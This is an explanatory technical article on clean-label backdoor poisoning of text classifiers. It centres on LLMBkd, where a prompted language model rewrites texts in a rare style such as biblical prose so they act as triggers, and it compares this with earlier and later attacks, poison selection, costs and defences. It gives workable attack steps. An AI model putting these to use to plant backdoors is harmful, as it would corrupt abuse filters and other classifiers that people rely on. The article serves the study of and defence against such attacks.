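# Clean-label text poisoning with language models

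## What is a clean-label text backdoor?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as abusive and acceptable. It learns from labelled examples, so anyone who can add examples to its training set can influence what it learns. To plant a clean-label text backdoor, an attacker adds correctly labelled texts that all belong to one class and share an unusual feature. The classifier learns to treat the feature as a sign of that class, and the attacker can then push other texts into the class by giving them the feature. In a line of research that began in 2023, the feature is a writing style, and the attacker prompts a language model to write the texts.

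Suppose a company trains an abuse filter on comments from public forums. An attacker posts a few dozen friendly comments, each containing the meaningless string "qb", and the company's annotators correctly label them non-abusive. Almost no other comment contains "qb", so the filter learns to associate the string with the non-abusive label. Later, the attacker adds "qb" to an abusive comment, and the filter lets it through. The filter treats everyone else's comments as it normally would, so the company has no obvious reason to suspect an attack. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) opens with a similar "qb" example, but its own attack, LLMBkd, uses a writing style instead of an odd string.

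### Terms and measures

The behaviour the attacker plants in the filter is a backdoor, and "qb" is its trigger. The target class is "non-abusive", the label the attacker wants for any text with the trigger. The planted comments are poisons, and the filter is the victim model.

In symbols, the clean training set is $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$, which is $N$ texts with their labels. The attacker adds a poison set $D^* = \{(x^*_j, y^*)\}_{j=1}^{M}$, whose $M$ texts all contain the trigger and all carry the target label $y^*$. The developer trains a classifier $\tilde{f}$ on both sets together. The attacker hopes that $\tilde{f}(x^*) = y^*$ for every text with the trigger, whatever its content, and that $\tilde{f}(x) = y$ for every ordinary text. In their survey of the field, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write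 the training as the minimisation of a sum with two parts:

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D} L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{(x^*,\,y^*)\in D^*} L(f(x^*),\, y^*)$$

$L$ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. The developer wants to minimise the first part but unknowingly minimises the second too, as the attacker intends, because the training program treats a poison like any other labelled text.

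Three numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is $M/N$, the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test texts that the victim model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test texts from other classes that the victim model assigns to the target class once they have the trigger. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the formula, here with $g$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $D_{bd}$ for the test texts whose true label is not $y^*$:

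$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{bd}|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_{bd}} \mathbb{1}\left[\tilde{f}(g(x)) = y^*\right]$$

Clean accuracy measures a backdoor's stealth. A backdoored model should perform well enough on held-out data to pass a developer's tests. Cruder kinds of data poisoning aim to make the model worse overall, which the developer will notice in the same tests.

Part of a reported attack success rate may not come from the poisoning, because clean classifiers also make mistakes. One with 93% accuracy already misclassifies some texts, and adding a trigger can cause more errors, particularly if that means rewriting the whole text. You et al. point out that on one set of offensive tweets, a rewrite that merely hides the swearing could get past the classifier by itself.

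### Right labels and wrong labels

Most early attacks on text were dirty-label attacks. The attacker takes an abusive comment, adds the trigger and changes the label to "non-abusive". In a clean-label attack the comment really is non-abusive, and the label stays as it was.

Wrong labels make the attacker's job much easier. When an abusive comment is labeled friendly, everything in it except the trigger "qb" points to the abusive class, so the classifier can only fit the false label by giving weight to "qb". When the comment really is friendly, its content already explains the label, and the classifier gains little by using the trigger.

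People who read the training data can spot wrong labels. Kirci and Gursoy give the example of a tweet full of hate speech that is labelled as containing none. A reader will question that label, and a second round of labelling will correct it. A clean-label poison survives relabelling because a careful annotator would choose the same label again. The attacker may not even need to touch the labels. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, note that the attacker can just add the texts to an unlabelled pool and let honest annotators label them.

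Clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples than attacks with wrong labels, eight to ten times as many according to Gupta and Krishna. They inserted the rare token "cf" into film-review sentences and trained BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, on the result. The attack reached a 100% success rate with fewer than 300 poisoned examples when the labels were wrong, but needed close to 3,000 when they were correct. In a training set of about 60,600, those are roughly 0.5% and 5% of the data, so someone checking a random sample by hand is far more likely to find a poisoned example in the clean-label case. On a set of spam emails, the clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 poisoned examples. That unbalanced the classes so much that clean accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 52.5%, which would make the attack easy to notice.

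The tenfold figure comes from one kind of trigger, a single rare token, and the penalty varies with the data. For classifiers trained on tables of numbers rather than text, the experiments in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) needed only two to three times the poisoning rate.

### What the attacker can touch

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) describes a developer who builds a classifier in the typical way, by downloading a pretrained model from a public library and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Those examples often come from the open internet. The paper assumes that the attacker can add texts to this data but cannot alter the model or the training process. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker can also submit any text to it, as any user can.

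You et al. consider two settings, which differ in what the attacker knows about the victim model. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about it. In the gray-box setting, the attacker knows the model's type, such as RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), but not its parameters. The gray-box attacker can then use poison selection, which means fine-tuning a stand-in of the same type on clean data, running all the candidate poisons through it, and planting only those that the stand-in is least likely to assign to the target class.

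A gray-box attacker may not need to know the victim's exact model type. Kirci and Gursoy tested different stand-ins against different victims on film reviews, with an inserted sentence as the trigger. Against a RoBERTa victim, poisons chosen with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) succeeded 86% to 91% of the time. Poisons chosen with an LSTM, an older kind of network, succeeded 5% of the time. So a stand-in from the same broad family as the victim was good enough in this test. The more demanding assumption is probably that the attacker has the victim's clean training set, or something close to it, to train the stand-in on.

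Papers also define terms such as "gray-box" differently, so success rates from two "gray-box" experiments may rest on quite different assumptions. For Cheng and colleagues, a gray-box attacker knows the model's architecture and the task but lacks the training data.

### Triggers before 2023

Until 2023, attackers mostly chose a particular word, phrase or sentence pattern as the trigger by hand, or trained a special model to produce one. Four of these hand-designed triggers are the usual baselines. Wencong You and colleagues applied all four to one fragment of a film review, "routine, harmless diversion and little else."

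| Attack | Trigger | The fragment with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | rare token | routine, harmless diversion and little else. cf |
| Addsent | inserted sentence | routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else. |
| SynBkd | syntactic template | if it's routine, it's not there. |
| StyleBkd | biblical style from a trained model | Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones; |

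BadNets began as an attack on image classifiers, and other researchers later adapted it to text. The attacker picks a few rare tokens, such as "cf", "mn" or "bb", and inserts them at random places. Addsent does the same with a fixed phrase. The phrase can suit the subject, but it is still inserted in the middle of a sentence someone else wrote. You et al. used "I read this comment" for social-media posts.

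SynBkd uses a grammatical template as its trigger instead of fixed words. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing network that rewrites sentences to fit a given template. They parsed the whole training set, counted how often each template occurred, and chose the rarest of the twenty that the network handled best. In the sets they tested, that was a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They discarded paraphrases that repeated words or had very low probability under another language model. The poisoned examples had wrong labels and made up a large share of the training data, 20% to 30%.

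StyleBkd uses a more diffuse trigger, the style of the text. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) restyled sentences with STRAP, which paraphrases a sentence into neutral prose and then rewrites it with a second model trained on texts in one particular style. They considered five styles: Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. They trained the victim model to tell original sentences from restyled ones and chose the style it recognised most easily. The poisons again carried wrong labels. Qi, Chen and colleagues also added a second loss to the training, which rewarded the victim model for telling poisons from clean texts. An attacker who can only contribute data cannot do this, so the success rates in the original paper were achieved by a stronger attacker than the one described above.

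The last two rows of the table also show a weakness. The original fragment is a lukewarm verdict on a film, but it is hard to find any verdict in either rewrite. If a rewrite loses the original meaning, its label may no longer be right, in which case the poison is not clean-label.

These triggers are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its removal method against three attacks, which use a rare token, an inserted phrase and the syntactic template. All three are dirty-label attacks that add triggers to 10% of the texts outside the target class and change those texts' labels.

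### Kallima: making correct labels work

*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tries to get the effect of a wrong label while keeping the labels correct. It alters texts from the target class until a clean classifier is no longer sure of their label, though a person would still give the same one, and then adds the trigger. Because the content no longer clearly indicates the label, a classifier trained on these texts relies more on the trigger.

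The procedure masks each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the target class falls, averaged over several classifiers. Starting with the word whose masking lowers the probability most, it tries substitutes that BERT proposes to fit the context, and it stops once the probability has dropped by more than a set threshold. For example, a clean classifier puts a news item about genetic mutations linked with "cot death" in the "world" class with a probability of 0.995. Changing "cot" to "sleep" lowers that to 0.912, and also changing "mutations" to "mutants" lowers it to 0.697. The total drop of 0.298 exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the trigger can now be added to the text.

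Chen and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using poisoned examples equal to 10% of the target class, or about 5% of the whole training set. A rare-word trigger with correct labels succeeded 56% of the time. Altering the texts raised that to 99%, compared with 100% for wrong labels. An inserted sentence used as the trigger reached 95% even without altered texts, which suggests that correct labels mainly hurt weak triggers. Gupta and Krishna later used much the same idea, with altered texts that a clean classifier misclassifies, and needed only about a fifth as much poison.

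The altered texts do not read well. For example, "Campanella gets the tone just right" became "Campanona gets the hue just correct", and the trigger still had to be added.

One of the triggers in the Kallima experiments has no inserted words. Chen and colleagues translated texts into Chinese and back into English, which makes them more formal, and used that formality as the trigger. With correct labels, this succeeded 67% of the time on film reviews, and 80% with the word substitutions added. On news, which is already formal, it succeeded 33% of the time without the substitutions. The style produced by machine translation was enough to act as a trigger, provided the surrounding texts did not share it.

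### The four test sets

You and colleagues ran their experiments on four English datasets. The accuracy figures below are for RoBERTa with no poison in the training data.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Training texts | Test texts | Clean accuracy | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews | 2 | 6,920 | 1,821 | 93.0% | positive |
| HSOL | tweets | 2 | 5,823 | 2,485 | 95.2% | non-toxic |
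| ToxiGen | machine-written statements | 2 | 7,168 | 896 | 86.3% | non-toxic |
| AG News | news items | 4 | 108,000 | 7,600 | 95.3% | world |

A 1% poisoning rate means about 69 planted reviews in SST-2 and 1,080 planted news items in AG News. Gupta and Krishna used a much larger version of SST-2, so their poison counts do not apply to this one.

The texts in SST-2 are lowercase fragments of reviews, with stray spaces around the punctuation. A fluent rewrite with normal capitals would stand out for its formatting alone, and the classifier could learn the formatting instead of the style. You et al. edited the restyled poisons by hand to match the dataset's format.

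HSOL and ToxiGen are both used to test abuse detection, but ToxiGen is considerably harder. The offensive tweets in HSOL are full of profanity, so they are easy to classify and it is hard for a weak trigger to change the prediction. ToxiGen consists of implicit hate speech and harmless counterparts, all written by a language model, and even a clean classifier gets about one text in seven wrong.

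## How does a language model write correctly labelled poison?

LLMBkd rewrites texts with an off-the-shelf language model, whereas StyleBkd used a specially trained network. The attacker prompts the model in ordinary English to rewrite texts in a chosen style so that they fit the target class. From here on, "generator" means the model that does this rewriting. Wencong You and colleagues used two OpenAI models as generators, mostly gpt-3.5-turbo, without further training.

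### Choosing a target class and a style

The attacker's goal determines the target class, but the attacker can choose the style much more freely. Wencong You and colleagues reused StyleBkd's five styles and added several for which a training corpus would be awkward to collect, including a 1940s gangster film, a sports commentator, Yoda from *Star Wars* and a sheep. They also tried plain rewriting, where the instruction names no style, and found it a weaker trigger on some datasets.

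A usable style has to be rare in the clean data, but readers notice rare styles, so You and colleagues expect attackers to look for a moderately rare one. The generator must also be able to write in that style. GPT-3.5 could put short sentences into Yoda's inverted word order, but it was less reliable with long ones.

### Rewriting the seeds

Each poison starts from a seed, an existing text of the same kind as the training data. The language model is instructed to rewrite the seed in the chosen style and to make it mildly positive for film reviews, or non-toxic for abuse detection. The seed can therefore come from either class. If it is a hostile review, the model changes the opinion along with the style, and "positive" becomes the correct label.

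Wencong You and colleagues do not explain why the reviews should be only mildly positive. Mild praise probably helps the attack because it is a weaker sign of the positive label than strong praise, so the classifier learns to rely more on the style.

News topics need a different approach, because a generator can turn a bad review into a good one by changing a few words but would have to invent a different event to turn a football result into world news. For AG News, You and colleagues therefore took seeds only from the target class, "world", and asked the generator just to apply the style. This still leaves the attacker enough seeds, since roughly a quarter of the training items are world news, far more than a 1% attack needs.

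You and Lowd followed the same rule in their later work and also applied it to blog posts sorted by the writer's age group. The correct label is less clear for these posts, because if a language model rewrites a post by a 25-year-old, it is debatable whether the result still belongs in the "20s" class.

The exact wording of the instruction mattered little. You et al. tried a second phrasing, and also a longer prompt with five to seven examples of the style. The examples made the attack slightly weaker, which the researchers attributed to so few examples covering too little of the style's vocabulary and phrasing. Changing the sentiment in one request and the style in a second doubled the number of queries and produced similar texts.

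For SST-2, You et al. also gave the rewrites the dataset's odd formatting, so that the experiment would test style alone. They knew of no earlier work that did this, so earlier results for paraphrasing attacks on SST-2 may partly reflect formatting. A real attacker might prefer to keep the rewrites' capital letters as an extra signal, even though they make the poisons easier to notice.

### Planting the poisons and using the backdoor

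The attacker then adds the poisons to the training set (69 of them for a 1% attack on SST-2), and the developer trains the classifier as usual. With that many biblical poisons, clean accuracy was about 94%, compared with 93% for the unpoisoned model.

To use the backdoor, the attacker has the generator rewrite a new text in the same style but with content from outside the target class. The attacker asks for negative sentiment for film reviews and extreme toxicity for abuse detection. For news, the attacker keeps the same instruction and starts from an item on another topic.

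The fragment "routine, harmless diversion and little else" becomes "Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance" in biblical style, and any reader would call the rewrite negative. A victim model trained on the 69 biblical poisons classified 92% of such negative biblical reviews as positive, even without poison selection.

Real use would be somewhat harder than the experiment, because someone with a particular abusive message needs the rewrite to keep that message. The experiment only requires the rewrite to be negative or toxic, and the attack success rate does not measure whether it keeps anything else from the original.

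### One review in several styles

To show the range of styles, You and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite a few reviews without specifying a sentiment. One of the original reviews read "one long string of cliches."

| Style | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Yoda | A string of cliches, one it is. |
| Police officer | This case involves a series of cliches that were strung together. |
| Sheep | Baah-a-long string of cliches, baah! |
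| Gen-Z | It's lit fam, with all the cliches you can imagine. |

The first three are still complaints, but the Gen-Z version calls the film "lit", which is praise. A version in the voice of a grandparent also turns the clichés into "time-honored values". Some styles seem to carry a sentiment of their own, which can override the reviewer's, so the instruction for making poison has to state the sentiment as well as the style.

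You and colleagues ran a second review through both systems, which allows a comparison with StyleBkd. The original review, "as an actress, madonna is one helluva singer", reads as a joke at Madonna's expense.

| Style | LLMBkd | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Madonna shows her mettle as an actress with a stunning voice. | As an actress madonna's one helluva song |
| Shakespeare | As a performer, Madonna is quite the songstress! | Madonna is one helluva singer as an actor goes. |
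| Tweets | Madonna is an incredible actress and even better singer! | Madonna is one helluva singer. |

GPT-3.5 removes the joke and praises her, as the instruction requires. StyleBkd's model barely changes the style. Its tweet and its song lyric are identical. When given the "routine, harmless diversion" fragment to turn into a tweet, it returned the fragment unchanged, and a poison like that contains no trigger. GPT-3.5 also sometimes produces a weak imitation of the style. For example, "quite the songstress" doesn't sound much like Shakespeare.

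### What the attacker no longer needs

A StyleBkd attacker has to collect text in each new style and train a model on it, whereas an LLMBkd attacker changes a few words of the instruction. This let You and colleagues test 14 styles on film reviews, compared with StyleBkd's five, though they tested only four on each of the other three datasets.

The LLMBkd attacker can also control content. StyleBkd's model has no setting for sentiment, so to get correct labels its attacker must start from texts in the target class and hope that the rewriting preserves their meaning.

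Generating the poison is cheap. At 2023 prices, 10,413 rewrites of film reviews in each of 14 styles cost You et al. about $56, or roughly 0.04 cents per text. The 69 poisons for a 1% attack on SST-2 therefore cost less than three cents, and the 1,080 for AG News about 42 cents. The other generator, text-davinci-003, cost ten times as much, or about 27 cents for SST-2. An attacker who plans to use poison selection will want many more candidates, but all 10,413 rewrites in one style cost only about $4.

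### Are the labels right?

LLMBkd is a clean-label attack only if the generator follows its instructions. Wencong You and colleagues checked this on SST-2 by asking people to judge the sentiment of the texts.

They first tried using crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels. They accepted only adults in the US with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, and seven workers judged each text. The majority agreed with the original label on just 103 of 199 unaltered reviews, about what chance would give, so the workers' judgments were useless for checking the poisons. The result also casts doubt on the idea that an attacker can leave the labelling to honest annotators, because annotators like these would have labelled the poisons and the rest of the dataset nearly at random.

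You et al. then hired five computer science graduate students, all native English speakers from outside the project. Each student judged the same 600 texts, 100 from each of six sources.

| Source of the 100 texts | Majority agreed with the label | At least four of five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBkd, tweets | 100 | 98 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 98 | 96 |
| Original reviews | 97 | 89 |
| StyleBkd, tweets | 89 | 81 |
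| SynBkd | 80 | 66 |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 78 | 56 |

Half of the 600 texts were positive and half were negative, so the check covered both the kind of text an attacker plants and the kind the attacker submits later. The LLMBkd texts did slightly better than the originals. Wencong You and colleagues explain that some SST-2 fragments are too incomplete to judge, while the generator tends to write whole sentences. The generator was also told which sentiment to express, whereas the older attacks alter an existing text and can only keep its sentiment or lose it.

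You and Lowd repeated the check in 2025 with seven students and a different generator, Llama 3. The tweet style and plain rewriting both scored 100%, the original reviews 93% and the biblical style 87%. The gap between the last two means little because there were at most 20 texts per attack. For example, 13 right out of 14 would give 93%, and 13 out of 15 would give 87%.

SynBkd, however, fell from 80% in the first check to 18% in the second, a drop far too large to be chance. A likely reason is that You and Lowd used poison selection with every attack. Selection favours texts that a clean classifier does not classify as positive, and when a paraphraser often garbles the meaning, many of those texts really are not positive. Much of SynBkd's poison in that experiment was therefore mislabelled, and the wrong labels explain part of its success rate.

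Both checks used only film reviews. The two abuse datasets are a harder case, particularly the test texts, for which GPT-3.5 had to write extremely toxic messages. If it wrote something milder, "non-toxic" may sometimes have been the right answer, and the attack success rate would count those correct answers as successful attacks. The film review figures are therefore more trustworthy.

### BGMAttack: similar rewriting, wrong labels

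Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, proposed a related attack called BGMAttack, which also uses gpt-3.5-turbo as its main generator. It is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker takes texts from outside the target class, has ChatGPT rewrite them, and changes their labels to the target class. The attacker tells ChatGPT to keep the sentiment and approximate length but use clearly different wording. The attacker doesn't specify a style, because the trigger is meant to be the traces that ChatGPT's usual wording leaves in a text.

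In the main experiments, Li and colleagues poisoned about 30% of the training texts in the class under attack, or 15% of the whole training set. The victim model was BERT. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how well a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text, with lower values for more predictable text.

| Dataset | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, before and after poisoning | Perplexity, original and rewritten |
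|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.2% | 91.9%, 86.4% | 235, 77 |
| AG News | 98.2% | 93.5%, 92.1% | 107, 33 |
| Amazon reviews | 99.4% | 95.4%, 95.3% | 43, 30 |
| Yelp reviews | 99.5% | 96.7%, 96.1% | 47, 25 |
| IMDb film reviews | 99.5% | 94.0%, 92.6% | 30, 24 |

The average success rate over the five datasets is 97.35%. The final version of the paper, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), leaves out AG News. The average over the other four datasets is 97.14%, but the abstract still gives 97.35%.

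These rates are not comparable with LLMBkd's, because wrong labels make the attack much easier and 15% is a very high poisoning rate. On SST-2, that rate lowered clean accuracy by more than five points, which a developer might well notice. Lower poisoning rates also worked on longer texts, with 92% success on Amazon reviews at 1% and 91% on AG News at 3%. When Li and colleagues trained the poisoned model for three more rounds on clean data, the attack's success fell to 56% on SST-2 but stayed between 85% and 97% on the other datasets.

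The rewrites are fluent. They have lower perplexity than the human originals on every dataset, and in the final version of the paper they average 1.3 grammar errors per text across the four datasets, compared with about 5.9 for the originals. But low perplexity does not guarantee that a text makes sense. Li and colleagues also tried BART, a summarising model, as the generator. It reduced a customer's complaint about fake silver to "It was not to be. Not like it was" and similar sentences. BART's rewrites of Amazon reviews had an average perplexity of only 13, and the attack still succeeded 99% of the time.

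Li and colleagues also report that ChatGPT's rewrites kept the original sentiment 86% of the time, far more often than those of the other paraphrasing attacks. This figure deserves less weight because they used gpt-3.5-turbo both to write the rewrites and to check their sentiment, and some of the other results of that check are hard to believe. According to those results, inserting a neutral sentence about watching a 3D movie changed the sentiment of most SST-2 reviews, and StyleBkd's rewrites kept the sentiment only 2% of the time. But the students in You and colleagues' check found the labels of most StyleBkd texts correct.

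In any case, keeping the sentiment is a mixed blessing for a dirty-label attack, because it makes the wrong label easier to spot.

Automatic checks had limited success. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged about a quarter of the rewrites and 8% of the human texts. It did worst on SST-2, where it caught 3% of the rewrites. ONION, a defence that deletes words which make a text more surprising, lowered the attack's success rate by seven percentage points on SST-2 and by three or less on the other datasets. RAP, which checks how a prediction changes when a rare word is added, cut the success rate to 65% on Amazon reviews but left it at about 85% or higher on the other datasets.

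A further experiment casts doubt on whether the trigger is ChatGPT's wording in general. The instruction normally gives ChatGPT the role of a linguistic expert. Li and colleagues made a second set of rewrites using the role of a schoolchild, and tested victim models trained on one set on texts from the other.

| Role used for the poisons | Success with expert test texts | Success with schoolchild test texts |
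|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 31% |
| Schoolchild | 52% | 87% |

The victim models seem to have learned the style that goes with each role. If they had learned to recognise ChatGPT's writing in general, the role should have made little difference. The samples fit this reading. In the complaint about fake silver, the customer's finger turned green. The schoolchild version still has a finger turning green, but the expert version has "my digit acquired a green hue". These rewrites have a style even though nobody asked for one, so BGMAttack may be closer to LLMBkd than its description suggests.

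### Cbat, CleanBattack and other designs

Like LLMBkd, Cbat keeps the labels correct and uses text style as the trigger, but the attacker builds the generator instead of sending instructions to an existing one. In *Exploring Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defense in Language Models*, Zhao, Luu and colleagues (2024) adapt a pretrained model into a sentence rewriter by prompt tuning, which can work with only a few examples. Cbat therefore takes more effort than LLMBkd, which needs no training, and less than StyleBkd, which uses a full style corpus. The researchers also propose a defence that looks for poisons among the training texts with the lowest loss, which are the ones the victim model fits most easily.

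Du, Ju and colleagues (2024) also use prompted text generation in *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text*. They argue that researchers designing earlier attacks gave too little attention to fluency and meaning, which made the poisoned texts easy to detect.

In *CleanBattack*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) design vectors to act as triggers and plant them by replacing words with synonyms. They describe no language model that rewrites whole texts, so the attack is closer to Kallima's word substitutions than to LLMBkd. Its main attraction for an attacker is that it requires knowledge of only the target-class training data. Its reported success rates are 6.3% and 15.9% higher than the baseline's.

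## Why does the classifier learn the style when the labels are right?

LLMBkd succeeded 92% of the time on SST-2 with only 69 poisoned reviews written in a biblical style. This is surprising because a classifier can learn correctly labelled poison from its content, so it should gain little from learning the trigger.

Some triggers fail when the labels are correct. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of photographs from a ten-class dataset. With wrong labels, 75 photographs with the pattern were enough for a very effective attack. The attack mostly failed with correct labels, even when the pattern was on 1,250 photographs, a quarter of the target class. The success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

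The usual explanation for successful attacks is that the trigger is rare in the clean data and the poisons are hard to classify from their content alone.

### Shortcut learning

A classifier learns whatever features predict the labels in its training data, including features that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, and reliance on it shortcut learning. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews. If professional critics write formally and give low ratings, while other drinkers write casually and give high ones, a classifier may learn that formal language means a low rating. It will then misclassify a formal but enthusiastic review.

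Zhou and colleagues tested whether writing style can act as a shortcut. They had Llama 2 rewrite Yelp reviews in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. All five-star reviews were in Shakespeare's style and all one-star reviews in Hemingway's, with a mixture of the two for the ratings in between. BERT, trained on these reviews, predicted the rating correctly 60% of the time when the test reviews had the same pairing of style and rating. When the researchers reversed the pairing, accuracy fell to 33%. On short texts labelled with one of four emotions, it fell from 74% to 19%, which is worse than random guessing.

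For comparison, Zhou and colleagues distributed the word "honestly" across the ratings and emotions in the same way. Reversing that pairing cut accuracy from 63% to 36% on the reviews and from 91% to 20% on the emotions. A style was therefore about as strong a shortcut as a fixed word. Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters also did worse in every reversed test, though their accuracy usually fell less than BERT's.

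This experiment shows that classifiers can learn a style as a shortcut, but the conditions were much more favourable than in a poisoning attack. Every training text had one of the two styles, whereas an LLMBkd attacker controls about one text in a hundred.

Shortcuts are hard to notice in ordinary testing. Classifiers meant to recognise style can rely on topic instead. *Style or Content?* (2026) explains that their scores may not reveal this because the test data often pairs style and topic in the same way as the training data, so the paper deliberately varies the pairing. A backdoor is hard to notice because the developer's test set contains hardly any texts in the trigger style.

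### Why a rare style is a good shortcut

Suppose half of the 6,920 reviews in SST-2 are positive, and an attacker adds 69 positive reviews that share some feature. If a tenth of the clean reviews already have the feature, split evenly between the classes, then 415 of the 761 reviews with the feature are positive. That is 55%, so the feature is almost useless for predicting the label. If no clean review has the feature, all 69 reviews with it are positive, so it predicts the label perfectly.

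According to You et al., the classifier in LLMBkd also learns the style as a shortcut if it differs enough from the styles in the clean data. A whole style probably has a further advantage over a single rare word, because it shows in vocabulary, grammar and word order at once, so even a short text is likely to contain some sign of it.

### Why hard poisons teach the trigger

The style is a reliable predictor because it is rare, but whether the classifier learns to use it also depends on how wrong its predictions on the poisons would be without it.

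A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For a text whose label is the target class $t$, it is

$$L = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative with respect to the target logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

Training lowers the loss by raising the target-class logit $z_t$ on each poisoned text by an amount proportional to $1 - p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the classifier already gives the target class. A poison with $p_t = 0.30$ therefore contributes 35 times as much as one with $p_t = 0.98$ (0.70 versus 0.02).

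The effect on the trigger is easiest to see in a simplified classifier, where the target logit is a sum of weights, one for each feature of the text. Let $w_s$ be the weight for the style. Every text in that style with the target label raises $w_s$ in proportion to $1 - p_t$. Every text in that style with a different label lowers it in proportion to $p_t$. Over one pass through the training data, the change is roughly

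$$\Delta w_s \;\propto \sum_{\substack{\text{in the style,}\\ \text{target label}}} (1 - p_t) \;\;- \sum_{\substack{\text{in the style,}\\ \text{other labels}}} p_t$$

If the style is rare in the clean data, the second sum is close to zero, so almost nothing cancels the effect of the poisons. If the poisons are hard, the first sum is large. For 69 poisons, it is about 1.4 when the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 0.98, and about 48 when that probability is 0.30.

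Easy poisons still raise the weight a little, so an attacker can compensate by using more of them. This fits Gupta and Krishna's result, where a rare token worked with correct labels once there were almost 3,000 poisons.

Hard poisons also lead to a larger final weight on the style. With two classes, raising the probability of a hard poison's label from 0.30 to 0.98 requires increasing its log-odds from about −0.85 to about +3.9. The classifier has to add about 4.7, and the easiest way is to put more weight on the style. A hostile review that a clean classifier gives only a 2% chance of being positive has log-odds of about −3.9. If the attacker rewrites that review in the trigger style, the extra 4.7 is enough to make the poisoned classifier call it positive.

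The formula for the logit is exact, but the argument about the style's weight is only an approximation for a model like RoBERTa, which does not have a separate weight for each feature. The classifier could also fit a hard poison by learning more about its content, or by memorising it. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses the trigger instead.

### Measuring the reliance on the trigger

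The most direct measurement comes from images. Tsipras and colleagues made correctly labelled photographs harder to classify. They either used an image generator to blend each photograph slightly towards another class, or made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. A person would still give each photograph the same label. With the pixel changes, 75 poisoned photographs were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes.

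They then tracked the loss on 300 poisoned images during training. With the trigger present, the loss was about the same as on clean images, and often much lower. When they removed the trigger, the loss on those 300 images stayed high throughout training. The classifier therefore relied heavily on the trigger to label these images correctly and had not learned to recognise them by their content.

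Another experiment suggests that the best poisons are misleading as well as hard to classify. Tsipras and colleagues added random noise to the images before adding the trigger. A little noise generally helped the attack, but a lot made it ineffective. They suggest that when an image shows almost nothing, the classifier learns to use the trigger only when there is nothing else to go on. In an actual attack, the image's content clearly points to another class. A poison whose content points to the wrong class teaches the classifier to follow the trigger despite such content.

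For text, the evidence comes from an experiment in which You et al. added texts in the trigger style with labels other than the target, about eight for every ten poisons, and retrained the classifier. These texts supply the terms of the second sum in the formula above. The success rate of the biblical attack fell from 97% to 51% on SST-2 and from almost 100% to 5% on HSOL. All the poisons were still in the training data, so the attack must depend on the style occurring almost only with the target label.

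### Poison selection

An attacker who accepts this explanation will want the hardest poisons available. Poison selection finds them by ranking the candidates with the stand-in classifier. You and colleagues put the rewrites that the stand-in gets wrong first, followed by those it nearly gets wrong. To obtain 69 poisons for SST-2, an attacker might rewrite all 6,920 training reviews. This takes little computing. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on one data-centre GPU took You and colleagues about 13 minutes for SST-2 and five and a half hours for AG News.

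The table gives success rates on SST-2 with 1% poison.

| Attack | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% | 9% |
| Addsent | 19% | 86% |
| StyleBkd, Bible | 19% | 45% |
| SynBkd | 27% | 52% |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 92% | 97% |

Selecting hard poisons helped the inserted sentence most, while LLMBkd had little room to improve. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Selection did not make every trigger effective. The success rate of BadNets stayed close to 7%, the share of texts that a clean classifier gets wrong anyway, possibly because BadNets uses several different tokens, which leaves only a few poisons for each.

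Kirci and Gursoy tested the idea more widely, in 48 combinations of four hand-designed triggers, three datasets and four types of victim model. They poisoned 2% of the training data and compared random choice with three ways of choosing texts from the target class. "Minimum" takes the texts with the lowest probability of the target class, as You and colleagues do. "Above50" takes texts that the stand-in classifies correctly but with a probability barely over 0.5. "Below50" takes texts that it misclassifies by a small margin.

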